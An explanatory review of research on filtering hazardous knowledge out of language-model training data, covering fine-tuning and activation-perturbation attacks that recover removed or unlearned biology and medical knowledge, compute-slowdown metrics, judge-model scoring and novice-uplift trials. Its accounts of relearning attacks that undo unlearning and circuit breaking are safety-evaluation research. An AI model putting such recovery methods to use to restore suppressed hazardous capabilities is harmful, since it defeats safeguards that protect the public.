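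The filtered models provide a rough reference point for speed of recovery, which Deeb and Roger found missing. The circuit-broken model caught up with the baseline far sooner than the filtered models, which fits the idea that further training mostly uncovered knowledge it already had.

Learning speed is only a rough measure of missing knowledge, because it depends on more than what a model already knows. The filtered models that had trained on deliberately false biology papers seemed to learn slightly more slowly during adversarial fine-tuning, even though those papers had often raised their scores. A model that learns a subject more slowly therefore doesn't necessarily know less about it.

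If filtered models resist further training because they lack facts, filtering should offer little protection against behaviour that needs no particular facts. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with two 1.7-billion-parameter models from Maini and colleagues, one of which was trained on data filtered to remove toxic and otherwise harmful text. They fine-tuned both to comply with harmful requests. On average, the filtered model was only slightly more resistant than the unfiltered one. The models are small, and the two experiments differ in many other ways, but the contrast is what one would expect if the resistance comes from missing facts.

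### Disturbing the models' internal activity

When O'Brien and colleagues perturbed the models' internal activity, the filtered models' multiple-choice scores rose but their cloze scores did not. This result fits less neatly than the others.

Deep Ignorance tentatively suggests that the perturbation brought out general test-taking tricks, which is plausible. Tuning the perturbation to push the models towards correct answers rewards anything that helps them pick the right letter more often, including closer attention to clues in the options.

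*The Future of Facts* suggests a less reassuring explanation. A model that can still recognise a fact but no longer produce it might pick the right answer from a list, yet fail to rate that answer as the most probable text. Multiple-choice questions depend more on recognition, while cloze scoring is closer to production. On this view, the perturbation brought out weak but real knowledge of biology that cloze scoring was too demanding to detect.

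The results for circuit breaking count against another possible explanation, that the perturbation works badly with cloze questions. The strongly filtered model and the one with latent adversarial training both started at 24.44% on cloze, but O'Brien and colleagues report that filtering held up better than latent adversarial training under the perturbation. The perturbation therefore seems to have raised the cloze score of a model that did have the knowledge. If so, the filtered models' failure to respond to it on cloze is evidence that they had less knowledge to bring out.

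Test-taking habits seem to be the best explanation, but the experiment can't rule out faint knowledge. Giving the perturbed models the answer options without the questions would help distinguish the two, since any gain could not come from understanding the questions. O'Brien and colleagues found that adding circuit breaking to a filtered model made it more resistant to the perturbation, which is consistent with both explanations.

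### How much of a barrier this is

All these results depend on how well O'Brien and colleagues attacked their own models. In the preprint, they caution that such tests give only a lower bound on the worst possible behaviour, but they left this caution out of the shorter list of limitations in the conference version.

Research on unlearning shows why the warning matters. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026), none of the unlearning methods tested prevented relearning once the testers had tried enough variations of the training. With fewer variations, some of the methods might have appeared to work. Filtered models may be less exposed to this problem because they have no suppression for a better attack to undo, but such an attack could still teach them the missing knowledge faster.

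Deep Ignorance acknowledges that the training was also modest in absolute terms. The 305 million tokens come to about 0.06% of the 550 billion on which each model originally trained. Someone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning can almost certainly run thousands more at little extra cost.

They expect the main obstacle to be a shortage of good training text. WMDP cost more than $200,000, so they infer that collecting suitable text could take tens of thousands of dollars and a good deal of expert time. They think text about genuine hazards would be harder to assemble than text about the proxy subject.

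The argument is reasonable but rests on thin evidence. The $200,000 paid for both exam questions and papers in three fields, so it is a poor guide to the price of biology text alone. O'Brien and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody yet understands how the effort put into such a collection relates to what a model learns from it. Their experiments support the narrower claim that people with no relevant text gain nothing from training a filtered model on unrelated data, although such training was enough to undo circuit breaking.

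### A test that nobody seems to have published

EleutherAI has released 18 models from the project, including the filtered and circuit-broken ones, and has invited other researchers to look for weaknesses in the filtering. One obvious way to do this is Deeb and Roger's test, which involves retraining a model on some facts and testing it on others. As of December 2026, no one appears to have published results from such a test on these models.

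Researchers still use the method on unlearned models. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) applies it to WMDP's biology and cybersecurity questions and to historical dates, and evaluates unlearning methods by the model's accuracy on the held-out facts after retraining.

The Deep Ignorance models would suit this test unusually well, because a filtered model is close to one that never learned the facts, a comparison that Deeb and Roger lacked for pretrained facts. If the filtered model improved on the held-out questions about as much as a circuit-broken model did, the likely cause would be patterns that the questions share. If the circuit-broken model improved much more, the difference would be a fair estimate of the knowledge that circuit breaking had left in the weights.

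## Medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in: text prediction, exams and open-ended answers

The Deep Ignorance tests scored models on fixed sets of candidate answers, so they don't show what a filtered model would write in response to an open-ended question. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (January 2026), Rathi and Radford tested this with a harmless subject, medicine. They removed medical text from the training data, tried to preserve closely related biology text, and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters.

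The researchers chose medicine mainly because they couldn't afford to train models large enough to show measurable dangerous capabilities, while a small model can learn some medicine. Even so, their 1.8-billion-parameter models did poorly on medical tests after training on ordinary web pages, so they had to train on educational ones. A harmless subject also allows more open testing. Researchers can use professional exams, ask the questions that worried people type into search engines, and publish the replies for anyone to check.

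Medicine is an imperfect stand-in for weapons knowledge. It is common in educational text (a classifier flagged 18% of the documents as medical), while weapons knowledge is presumably much rarer and more specialised. Many of the health questions also test single, widely known facts, which is very different from carrying out a technical project with many steps. The models that labelled the medical text were far more capable than the ones Rathi and Radford trained, but a company filtering data for its most capable model might not have a better model to do the labelling.

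### Hiding words instead of discarding documents

Suppose a travel article about the ferry island's bakeries mentions in one sentence that the blue boat leaves at noon. A document filter has to either discard the whole article or keep it all, including that sentence. A token filter can hide the sentence and keep the rest of the article.

Rathi and Radford compared a document filter with two token filters, masking and removal. Masking lets the model read medical words without training it to predict them. Removal also replaces those words with a blank placeholder, so the model never sees them. Only about 23% of the documents contained no medical tokens, so a filter that discards 18% of documents leaves many scattered medical sentences behind. It also discards non-medical text, which made up about half of the tokens in the flagged documents. In 521-million-parameter models, token filtering impaired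 medical prediction as much as document filtering did, but impaired biology prediction less.

### What corpus loss measures

Corpus loss is a model's average error in predicting the next token of text it has not trained on. Like the cloze score, it averages the logarithms of the token probabilities, but over running text instead of an answer. The sign is also reversed, so lower is better. Corpus loss needs no questions and works even for models too weak to pass any exam. Rathi and Radford measured it on medical papers, biology papers, and papers from other fields.

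They acknowledge that the measure favours masking, which directly stops the model from learning to predict medical words. A masked model might therefore have a high loss on medical text even if it had learned something from it. They also removed non-medical tokens from the medical test papers with the same labelling method they had used to train the token filter, so the loss is concentrated on the kind of words the filter was built to find.

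On unstripped text, facts account for only a small part of the average loss. A sentence about the blue ferry's noon sailing contains perhaps two words that require knowledge of the timetable, and the rest is ordinary English. *DETER* also used medicine as its removed subject. In its largest models, which had about a billion parameters, document filtering raised the loss by 0.21 on medical papers and by 1.27 on correct answers to medical questions. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability of a token fell by about 19% in the papers and 72% in the answers. When Roland and colleagues deleted the part of a network that held a subject, the extra loss similarly came mostly from a small number of specialised words.

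Loss on correct answers is closer to a test of knowledge, but a model trained on text with little medical vocabulary will assign low probability to any medical phrase, right or wrong. Cloze accuracy avoids much of this problem because it compares the correct answer with wrong answers that are usually medical phrases too.

### How a loss becomes a 7,000-fold slowdown

The study's best-known result is that token removal caused a "compute slowdown" of more than 7,000-fold in medicine for the largest model, against about 30-fold for document filtering. Rathi and Radford calculated these figures in four steps:

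1. They trained unfiltered models of several sizes and plotted each one's medical loss against the computation used to train it. With logarithmic scales on both axes, the points lie close to a straight line.
2. They measured the medical loss of a filtered model.
3. They used the line to estimate how much computation an unfiltered model would need to reach that same loss.
4. They compared this with the computation the filtered model had actually used.

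If loss falls with computation C as C^(−α), the slowdown is

(filtered loss / unfiltered loss)^(1/α),

where both models used the same amount of computation. Because α is small, a modest difference in loss becomes an enormous ratio. Take an invented case in which α is 0.05 and unfiltered models have these losses on text about the island's ferries:

| Computation (units) | Loss on ferry text |
|---|---|
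| 1 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 3.57 |
| 100 | 3.18 |
| 1,000 | 2.83 |
| 10,000 | 2.52 |

A filtered model trained with 10,000 units has a loss of 3.57. An unfiltered model reaches that loss with 10 units, so the slowdown is 1,000-fold, although the filtered model's loss is only about 41% higher than that of an unfiltered model of the same size. The calculation doesn't measure how many sailing times each model knows, which might be 60 for the unfiltered model and 5 for the filtered one.

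The reported slowdowns can also be expressed as model sizes. Rathi and Radford gave larger models proportionally more text, so computation grew roughly with the square of the number of parameters. A 30-fold slowdown therefore makes the 1.8-billion-parameter model equivalent to an unfiltered model of about 330 million parameters, and a 7,000-fold slowdown makes it equivalent to one of about 22 million. The smallest model in their series had 61 million parameters and used roughly a 900th of the largest one's computation. The 30-fold figure is thus within the range they measured, but the 7,000-fold figure seems to depend on extending the trend well below the smallest model, so it is better read as "several thousand, if the trend holds".

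Two models with the same medical loss may not have learned the same amount of medicine. A 22-million-parameter model predicts everything badly, including grammar. The filtered model writes good English but predicts medical words badly, so it may well have learned fewer medical facts than the tiny model with the same loss. *DETER* provides some evidence for this. After further training brought a filtered 521-million-parameter model's loss on medical papers down to the unfiltered model's level, its loss on correct medical answers was still 1.54 higher than the unfiltered model's. In this respect, the slowdown could understate how much knowledge is missing.

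The slowdown also grew with model size, which Rathi and Radford describe as filtering becoming more effective. But the filtered models' medical loss still fell with size, though more slowly than the baseline's. Roland and colleagues, who saw the same widening gap, suggest that small models improve on any subject mostly by learning general features of language, while larger ones gain more from the subject's own text. If so, the gap widens because the baseline learns more medicine. A large filtered model could still know more medicine than a small filtered one.

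Slowdowns from different studies are also hard to compare. In one of Roland and colleagues' experiments with children's stories, removing a topic left the model performing as well as a baseline that had completed 65% of its training, a slowdown of about 1.5-fold. They read that figure off a single model's learning curve, and the removed topic had much in common with the rest of the stories.

### Two exams near chance

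Rathi and Radford gave exams only to their largest models, because the smaller baselines were too weak to show whether filtering had any effect. They first trained the models on about 122,000 multiple-choice questions. Accuracy on held-out questions of the same kinds rose from 23% to 66%, so the models had learned the format.

The filtered models then scored around chance on questions from Indian medical entrance exams and the US medical licensing exam. Scores on other sciences and the humanities did not noticeably change, though token filtering slightly lowered biology scores. On the medical parts of MMLU, the token-filtered models scored below the document-filtered one, but Rathi and Radford do not describe any of these scores as near chance. The paper shows the results in charts, without exact figures.

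Cloze scoring of the models before their multiple-choice training gave similar results, with medical accuracy around chance and other subjects generally level with the baseline. In Deep Ignorance, by contrast, the filtered models fell to about chance on cloze but stayed around nine points above chance when they answered the robust questions by letter. Rathi and Radford's smaller models may have been worse at using clues in the answer options, or the medical exams may contain fewer of them. Either way, the agreement between formats makes it less likely that the low exam scores are due to one format.

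Using medical knowledge as a stand-in doesn't remove the floor effect. Once document filtering has brought a model's score close to chance, an exam can hardly show that token filtering removed more. The exams were also not independent of the filter, because Rathi and Radford based their definition of medicine mostly on the topics these three exams cover. They deliberately kept text on psychology, wellness, public health and pregnancy.

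### Free answers separated the filters

For the open-ended test, the researchers trained the largest models on 460,000 ordinary conversations, then asked them questions from HealthSearchQA, a set of commonly searched health questions. Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model, judged each reply for relevance, coherence and correctness.

According to the main text, token-filtered models were about four times less relevant and coherent than the baseline and correct ten times less often. The chart caption gives a threefold fall in relevance and coherence and up to a twentyfold fall in correctness. The discrepancy is probably small in absolute terms. If the baseline were correct 40% of the time, a tenfold fall would leave 4% and a twentyfold fall 2%, a difference of two answers in a hundred.

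Document filtering had a much weaker effect on the open-ended answers, even though it brought scores on the two exams down to around chance. This may be because common health facts are mentioned in passing in many kinds of articles, many of which a document filter leaves in place, while exam facts are more likely to be in specialised documents that it removes. If so, someone who relied on the two exams would have concluded that the filter removed nearly all the medical knowledge, when it had mainly removed the harder part.

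As a control, the models also responded to about 3,000 general instructions with no medical content. The filtered models did very slightly worse than the baseline, although this result comes from a single training run. Their poor medical answers therefore did not reflect a general loss of ability.

### What the models wrote

Rathi and Radford print the models' replies to five randomly chosen questions. When asked how to tell a cold from Covid, the baseline model compares symptoms and how long they last. All three filtered models answer as if "cold" meant low temperature. The document-filtered model puts the dividing line at 40°F, and the model trained with removal describes a cold as "a lack of heat".

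When asked whether diabetic retinopathy (eye damage caused by diabetes) can be corrected, the baseline mentions laser surgery and injections. The model trained with removal answers both yes and no, and writes about therapy as a counsellor might, recommending empathy. This fits the decision to keep text on psychology. These models seem to fill the gap with what they learned about the same words in other contexts, so the medical knowledge looks more missing than hidden, though five questions are too few to settle the matter.

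The samples also show that some medical knowledge got past the document filter. In its answer about blood clots in an artery, the document-filtered model correctly names anticoagulants, though it also repeats itself and gives some odd advice about physical therapy. The model trained with removal mentions only relieving and monitoring blood pressure.

### What the judge counted as correct

Open-ended questions give a model no answer options to exploit, but it can still guess on some of them. Two of the five printed questions can be answered yes or no. When asked whether lung cancer can be cured, the model trained with removal correctly answers "yes", then recommends regular lung cleaning.

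Claude, as judge, also had to decide whether each reply was factually correct in isolation, even if it did not answer the question. If someone asks when the blue ferry leaves and the model replies that ferries carry passengers, the reply passes, but a reply with the right sailing time and the wrong harbour might fail. The score is therefore closer to the share of replies free of factual errors than to the share of questions the model can answer.

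A reply counted as coherent if it read as fluent English, even if it made no sense. Much of the fall in correctness may come from lost fluency, since a reply that keeps repeating "cell division" can hardly be correct. If only fluent replies could count as correct, the share of fluent replies that were correct fell by a factor of 10/4 = 2.5 on the figures in the text, or 20/3 ≈ 6.7 on those in the caption. The lost fluency is still an effect of the filter, because the same models wrote normally about other things, but the tenfold fall in correctness does not measure missing facts alone.

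Even a few mistakes by the judge matter when correct answers are rare. Suppose a baseline answers 400 of 1,000 ferry questions correctly and a filtered model answers 10. If the judge wrongly passed 3% of the bad answers, it would report about 418 and 40, shrinking the difference from fortyfold to roughly tenfold. Wrongly failing the same share of each model's good answers would leave the ratio unchanged. Rathi and Radford report no comparison of Claude's verdicts with those of human markers, so the judge's error rates are unknown.

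Refusals are unlikely to explain the filtered models' poor results, since their printed replies all attempt an answer. In a separate experiment, Rathi and Radford trained the models to refuse health questions but follow other instructions. On new health questions, the model trained with removal refused about twice as often as the baseline, with no notable rise in refusals elsewhere. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

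They suspect that the model trained with removal learned to refuse when the words were unfamiliar. It could tell medical text from other text nearly as well as the baseline could, but small token-filtered models struggled to tell neurology from infectious disease. A model can learn to refuse questions on a subject it knows almost nothing about, so a refusal is poor evidence that it has knowledge it isn't revealing.

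### Open-ended tests on hazardous subjects

Few published tests of this kind cover models filtered to remove dangerous subjects. Roland and colleagues trained models without virology data at 800 million parameters, and others without cybersecurity or nuclear physics data at up to 5 billion. They measured only corpus loss, which they caution may not give a complete picture.

OpenAI's gpt-oss models are the closest case. O'Brien and colleagues note that OpenAI reports filtering the models' training data for safety but does not describe how. In OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), another model graded long written answers to questions about biological threats, and OpenAI checked the grading against a biosecurity expert's. Versions of gpt-oss trained not to refuse seemed able to put together relevant information in every area tested. However, they could browse the web, so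 the result does not show how much of that information came from their weights. OpenAI also had no otherwise identical models trained on unfiltered data to compare them with.

A low score can be just as hard to interpret, because a model that refuses to answer can look as if it lacks the knowledge. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes a free-response biology test on which human experts score about 20% and the developer's released models score about 0%, because the models always refuse.

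Recording refusals separately would prevent this mistake. In several biology tests from the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which compares the Beam model with twelve open models, a judge model classifies each free-form reply as a refusal or not, regardless of whether it is correct. The models answer the knowledge questions without tools. Using this design to compare a filtered model with its unfiltered baseline would come much closer to testing what filtering removed, though it would still miss facts that a model contains but can't state.

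## How much further training a filtered model needs

Fine-tuning can bring out facts that a model contains but can't output, so several studies measure removal by adversarially fine-tuning a filtered or unlearned model until it performs as well as the baseline and counting the tokens this takes. The token count is hard to interpret, although it is easy to obtain.

### Filtering, unlearning and suppression compared

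Glarou and Jaggi, in *DETER* (November 2026), filtered medical documents out of the training data of models with 113 million to 1.03 billion parameters. They left some of these models as they were and treated others with RMU after pretraining. For the rest, they adjusted the model at regular intervals during pretraining to make it worse at predicting some of the removed documents. They call this method suppression.

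They then fine-tuned each model on medical papers until its loss on other medical papers matched the baseline's. For each model, they used whichever of several settings reached that loss fastest. The table gives the number of tokens needed, in millions.

| Parameters | Document filter | Token filter | Document filter, then RMU | Document filter with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
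| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

At the largest size, the document-filtered model needed about a novel's worth of further training text, and the suppressed model needed twenty times as much. Suppression did little measurable harm to other abilities. The largest suppressed model predicted general text almost as well as the baseline, and its loss on correct answers rose by 4.09 for medical questions but only 0.59 for biology questions.

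The gap between filtering and suppression widened with model size, from threefold to twentyfold. This trend rests on one pretraining run per model, and the largest model had a gentler form of suppression. The document-filtered models also reached the target after only about three weight updates, so small differences in that column mean little. Even the direction of the trend depends on the unit. Larger models train on more text, and the suppressed models' requirement fell from about 0.017% to 0.010% of that text.

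### Why resistance does not show absence

A model trained on no medical text lacks as much medical knowledge as any model can, so any resistance to further training beyond what that model would show must have another source. The table therefore can't be read as a ranking of how much medicine each model lacks.

The document-filtered model is fairly close to that limit. In tests, its filter caught 99% of medical documents, and the suppressed model did its ordinary learning from the same remaining text. The token filter, which also catches passing mentions, raised the further training needed to only 0.23 million tokens. If absent knowledge accounts for a few hundred thousand tokens at most, then most of the suppressed model's 2.09 million have another cause.

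Suppression may have erased some of the medical knowledge that got past the filter, and Glarou and Jaggi leave open whether their models differ in leftover knowledge or in how they organise it. But some of their smaller experiments are hard to explain by missing text. At 113 million parameters, suppression made retraining harder even without a filter, when the model was also learning from medical documents in the ordinary way. At 224 million, starting suppression later in pretraining raised the retraining requirement from 4.1 to 6.8 times the document-filtered model's, although the filter and the number of suppression updates stayed the same.

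A model's initial loss is also a poor guide to how much retraining it needs. In models with 224 million parameters, two other variants of suppression raised the loss on medical papers by 8.1 and 25.2. The model with the larger increase needed less retraining, about 2.5 times as much as the document-filtered model, compared with 3.4 times for the other.

Suppression can also be the first stage of removal. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, trained small models on an artificial grammar, then fine-tuned them on sequences that used only some of its rules. The models soon stopped using the other rules in their output, but they lost the ability to interpret those rules in input only after orders of magnitude more training. A model trained on two languages and fine-tuned on one behaved similarly. Suppression throughout pretraining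 might therefore hide knowledge at first and gradually erode it. If so, a suppressed model could contain anything from most of the original knowledge to almost none.

The same difficulty applies to Deep Ignorance. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) reports that the filtered model's apparent resistance can be reproduced with little effort in the unfiltered model, which did train on the removed biology. If that holds up, slow relearning alone cannot distinguish a filtered model from an unfiltered one. The case that the filtered models lack the knowledge then depends more on other evidence, such as their near-chance cloze scores and their unchanged scores after benign fine-tuning.

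### Text prediction recovers before answers

Quick recovery is also ambiguous. A model can match the baseline's loss without knowing much medicine, so a document-filtered model that does so after 0.10 million tokens may not have known the medicine all along.

Before further training, the largest document-filtered model's loss on medical papers was only 0.21 higher than the baseline's. Both models had trained on educational web pages. The document-filtered model then trained further on medical papers, but its target was the baseline's loss without that extra training. It could therefore close the gap by learning the style of such papers, including their headings, stock phrases and ways of reporting results.

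Suppose a notice in the ferry island's newsletter has 100 tokens, five of which are sailing times. The baseline has an average loss of 2.6 on the ordinary words and 2.0 on the times, or 2.57 overall. A filtered model has the same loss on the ordinary words but 6.0 on the times, or 2.77 overall. Further training on a few newsletters with different sailing times adapts the filtered model to their style and lowers its loss on the ordinary words to 2.39. Its overall loss is now 2.57, the same as the baseline's, but it hasn't learned the sailing times in the notice, and its loss on them is still 6.0.

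Glarou and Jaggi checked for this by also measuring the loss on correct answers to medical questions, without showing the models a list of options. The figures below show how far each 521-million-parameter model's loss was above the baseline.

| Treatment | Before fine-tuning | When loss on papers matched the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Document filter | 1.37 | 1.54 |
| Token filter | 2.64 | 2.34 |
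| Document filter, then RMU | 5.35 | 1.63 |
| Document filter with suppression | 5.33 | 2.32 |

The document-filtered model had caught up completely on papers but hadn't closed any of the gap on answers. The RMU model's deficit dropped almost to the document-filtered model's level, so a small amount of training had undone nearly everything that unlearning added, while the filter's effect remained. The suppressed model also lost most of its extra deficit, but only after ten times as much training.

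Training on papers can lower the probability a model gives to any short answer, and the document-filtered model's loss on non-medical questions also rose slightly. This effect may explain part of the rise in its loss on medical questions from 1.37 to 1.54, but it is unlikely to have hidden a large gain in medical knowledge.

Longer training narrowed some of the differences. Glarou and Jaggi continued fine-tuning their two largest sizes well after the models matched the baseline on papers, up to about 16 million tokens for the largest. At the end, the suppressed models still did worse on medical questions than the document-filtered ones. They did no worse than the token-filtered ones, even though the largest suppressed model had needed nine times as many tokens as its token-filtered counterpart to match the baseline on papers.

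This also explains why the 0.10 million tokens in *DETER* and the 305 million in *Deep Ignorance* do not conflict. *DETER* reports how many tokens a model with about a billion parameters needed before it could predict medical papers as well as its baseline. *Deep Ignorance* reports how many tokens O'Brien and colleagues had used when they stopped training, with their 6.9-billion-parameter filtered models still behind the baseline on specific questions about a specialised area of biology. If they had stopped when their models could predict biology papers as well as the baseline, they might have reported a far smaller number. Glarou and Jaggi's number would have been larger if they had kept training until their model could also answer questions as well as its baseline.

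### Unlearned models with different starting points

Rathi and Radford ran much the same test on their medical models in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. At 1.8 billion parameters, the document-filtered model needed 1.5 times as many tokens as the unlearned model to match the baseline's loss on medical papers. The model trained with masking needed 3 times as many as the unlearned model, and the one trained with removal needed 13 times as many.

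In *DETER*, by contrast, the unlearned model needed about 1.5 times *more* training than the document-filtered one. Both teams used RMU, but Glarou and Jaggi applied it to a model whose training data they had already filtered, so their comparison measures what unlearning adds to filtering. Rathi and Radford apparently applied it to a model trained on unfiltered data, so theirs measures which of the two methods works better alone. The results can therefore differ without contradicting each other, even though both studies use the label "unlearned".

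Rathi and Radford's unlearned model also started with a loss about three times that of the model trained with removal, but most of this gap disappeared within a couple of updates. The filtered models recovered more gradually. Larger models of both kinds needed less fine-tuning as a share of their pretraining, and this share fell faster with size for the unlearned models.

Shilov and colleagues, in *Beyond Data Filtering* (December 2025), removed biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. They compared two filters with RMU, which they applied to the unfiltered model, and with knowledge localization. Like Roland and colleagues' method, localization confines a subject to a part of the network that the researchers then delete. The models needed the following amounts of biology text to return to the baseline's loss on biology articles:

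- 13 million tokens after RMU
- 85 million with a filter that removed only biology articles
- 92 million with a stricter filter that also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science
- 92 million after localization

The unfiltered training data contained about 137 million tokens of biology. The model with the narrower filter needed further training on the equivalent of roughly 60% of that amount, so it seems to have learned the subject anew. The unlearned model needed less than 10%, which suggests that much of its knowledge had survived.

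It is harder to tell whether the localized model's knowledge of biology was removed or only suppressed. The model had trained on every biology article, yet it took as long to recover as the strictly filtered model. That may reflect real removal, since deleting part of a network can remove knowledge it once had. General damage was not the main reason for the slow recovery. Shilov and colleagues compared the localized model with filtered models whose training they had stopped early to match its general ability, and it took about as long to recover as the one with the narrower filter. But the localized model's loss fell faster at first, which they take as a sign that they had removed some of the biology only superficially. The total of 92 million tokens doesn't show this early drop because it measures only how much training the model needed to reach the target.

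The token counts also differ widely. A 224-million-parameter document-filtered model in *DETER* needed 0.12 million tokens, while Shilov and colleagues' 254-million-parameter one needed about 700 times as many, although both studies filtered documents and measured loss. Differences in style probably explain much of this gap. Shilov and colleagues fine-tuned and tested on the same kind of encyclopedia article that the model had trained on, so it had no unfamiliar style to pick up and could improve mainly by learning biology. They also don't report searching for the fastest settings, and such a search could have lowered their totals.

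### What would make the figures comparable

O'Brien and colleagues compared their fine-tuning with that of ten earlier studies by number of examples and steps, but cautioned that such set-ups are difficult to compare. Those numbers measure the testers' effort. To compare what the training achieved, a report has to state at least the outcome measured, the level the model had to reach, the training text and the model's size. The figures for document-filtered models differ in nearly all of these respects.

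| Study | Outcome | Target | Training text | Parameters | Amount needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *DETER* | Loss on medical papers | Baseline's loss | Medical papers | 1.03 billion | 0.10 million tokens |
| Rathi and Radford | Loss on medical papers | Baseline's loss | Medical papers | 1.8 billion | 1.5 times the unlearned model's amount |
| Shilov and colleagues | Loss on biology articles | Baseline's loss | Encyclopedia articles, half on biology | 254 million | 85–92 million tokens of biology |
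| O'Brien and colleagues | Accuracy on biology questions | Baseline's accuracy | Biology papers | 6.9 billion | More than 305 million tokens |

How much further training a filtered model needs depends on the target. A weak baseline is easier to match than a strong one, and a model that nearly meets the target at the start will need little further training whatever the filter removed. The comparison also depends on whether the baseline received the same fine-tuning, since otherwise the filtered model has had training that the baseline lacks. Publishing the whole recovery curve would avoid having to choose a single target.

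A report also needs a never-exposed control, a model of the same design that trained on nothing about the subject and then received the same fine-tuning. Without it, there is no baseline for judging relearning times. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) makes a similar comparison for unrelated training text, between an unlearned model and one retrained without the target data, which ideally should not recover that data.

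Such a control would reveal both unusually fast and unusually slow recovery. If a model recovers much more slowly than the control, something besides missing knowledge is impeding its learning. Recovery at the same speed is expected if the knowledge is absent, but the model could also have kept some knowledge and acquired an obstacle to learning that cancels out the advantage.

Filtered models only approximate this control, and an invented subject would give a cleaner one. If researchers wrote a few thousand articles about the ferry island and added them to one model's training data but not another's, they could be sure the second model had never been trained on the island's sailing times.

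## From a low proxy score to a claim about danger

A never-exposed control can help show that a filtered model lacks the facts that a proxy benchmark tests. Developers usually also want to claim that the model could give little help to a person planning harm. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, applies two questions from scientific journal clubs to AI safety evaluations: what did the experiment measure, and which claims does that measurement support? A proxy benchmark measures whether a model can answer certain questions, and drawing a conclusion about danger from the score requires several more assumptions.

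Suppose a filtered model cannot name any ingredient of the ferry island's secret festival cake. It may still help a baker by planning the work, or by spotting from a photograph why the sponge sank. The baker may find the recipe online and paste it into the prompt. The model may also infer from the island's imports in festival week that the cake contains almonds. A much larger model with the same gap in its training data may do all this better than the small one the islanders tested.

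### What factual questions leave out

WMDP-Bio tests factual knowledge, but O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that harmful use may also require other abilities, such as reasoning about images or using software tools. A low WMDP-Bio score gives no information about these abilities. A successful filter leaves them intact, since losing them would also make the model worse at ordinary work, so the filtered model can still help an attacker in whatever ways depend on them.

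The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), released in 2025, is closer to practical work. It covers laboratory methods and experiments that have gone wrong, but it is still a proxy because it excludes explicitly hazardous material. Of the 279 questions in its July 2026 release, 172 require images. In the usual format, each question has four to ten statements, and a model scores only if it selects all the true ones and none of the false ones. If at least one statement is true, there are 15 possible selections from four statements and 1,023 from ten, so guessing scores far lower than on an ordinary four-option question.

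AI models do very well on this test. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier finding that the leading model outscored 94% of expert virologists, even within the experts' own specialities. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, Reflection's open-weight model Beam scored 52% on the 107 questions without images, while experts scored 21.1%.

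A high multiple-choice score can still overstate what a model can do without answer options. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports two tests of the practical knowledge that scientists gain from lab work. On the multiple-choice test, every model beat the 80th percentile of scientists with PhDs, which was 63%. The other test has 156 open-ended questions about faults in procedures that experts had used in their own laboratories. The 80th percentile on that test was 36.4%, and no model reached it. The tests differ in their questions as well as their format, so the comparison is only suggestive, and it may also be out of date. By November 2026, Beam had scored 37.9% on a set of free-form biology questions, where a score of 14% beats the average PhD biologist.

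Knowledge scores are also an uncertain predictor of performance on multi-step tasks. Beam came first among 13 open models on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, which asks about laboratory work with dangerous pathogens. It came eleventh on a task in which models used software to design DNA sequences, passing 82% of its completed attempts while three other models passed all of theirs. The design task has only ten items, and the top five models on the pathogen test were within a point of each other, so neither ranking is very reliable. Still, a reader who saw only the knowledge scores would have expected Beam to do better at design.

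Newer tests are designed to cover more of this work. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces 100 routine tasks that involve raw experimental data, because benchmarks built from the figures in scientific papers may miss the ambiguity of ordinary lab results. The filtering studies that included an unfiltered baseline measured multiple-choice accuracy, text prediction and written answers to health questions. None of those measurements involved images or tools, so it is unknown how much filtering impairs a model's help with the rest of the work.

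### Trials of novices with AI help

Zhang and colleagues tested whether AI helps novices answer hard biology questions. Participants worked on eight sets of computer-based tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Some could use several leading models from 2025 as well as the internet, and others had only the internet. Accuracy was about 5% without the models and just over 17% with them, or roughly 3.4 times as high. Zhang and colleagues report that AI made novices 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio.

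On VCT, novices scored 27.7% with AI and 5.1% without it, while experts without AI scored 22.2%. A cohort of only ten people from non-science backgrounds took the written and multiple-choice tests, so the exact sizes of these gains are uncertain. On many of the tests, the models alone scored higher than novices using them. On a molecular biology test, for example, the best model scored 49.2% and assisted novices scored 25.3%. A model's own score can therefore be a poor estimate of how well a novice will do with its help.

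The gap was wider in a real laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to work with either the internet alone or the internet and AI for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The novices worked without instruction on five tasks that together modelled producing a virus, using a harmless stand-in. The researchers chose the AI models partly for their high scores on tests such as VCT, and the models ran without the classifiers that normally block hazardous requests.

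Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Pooling all five tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

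These results are compatible with AI providing no benefit or a substantial one. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people finished, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial does show that access to models with expert-level test scores did not make most novices competent at laboratory work. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

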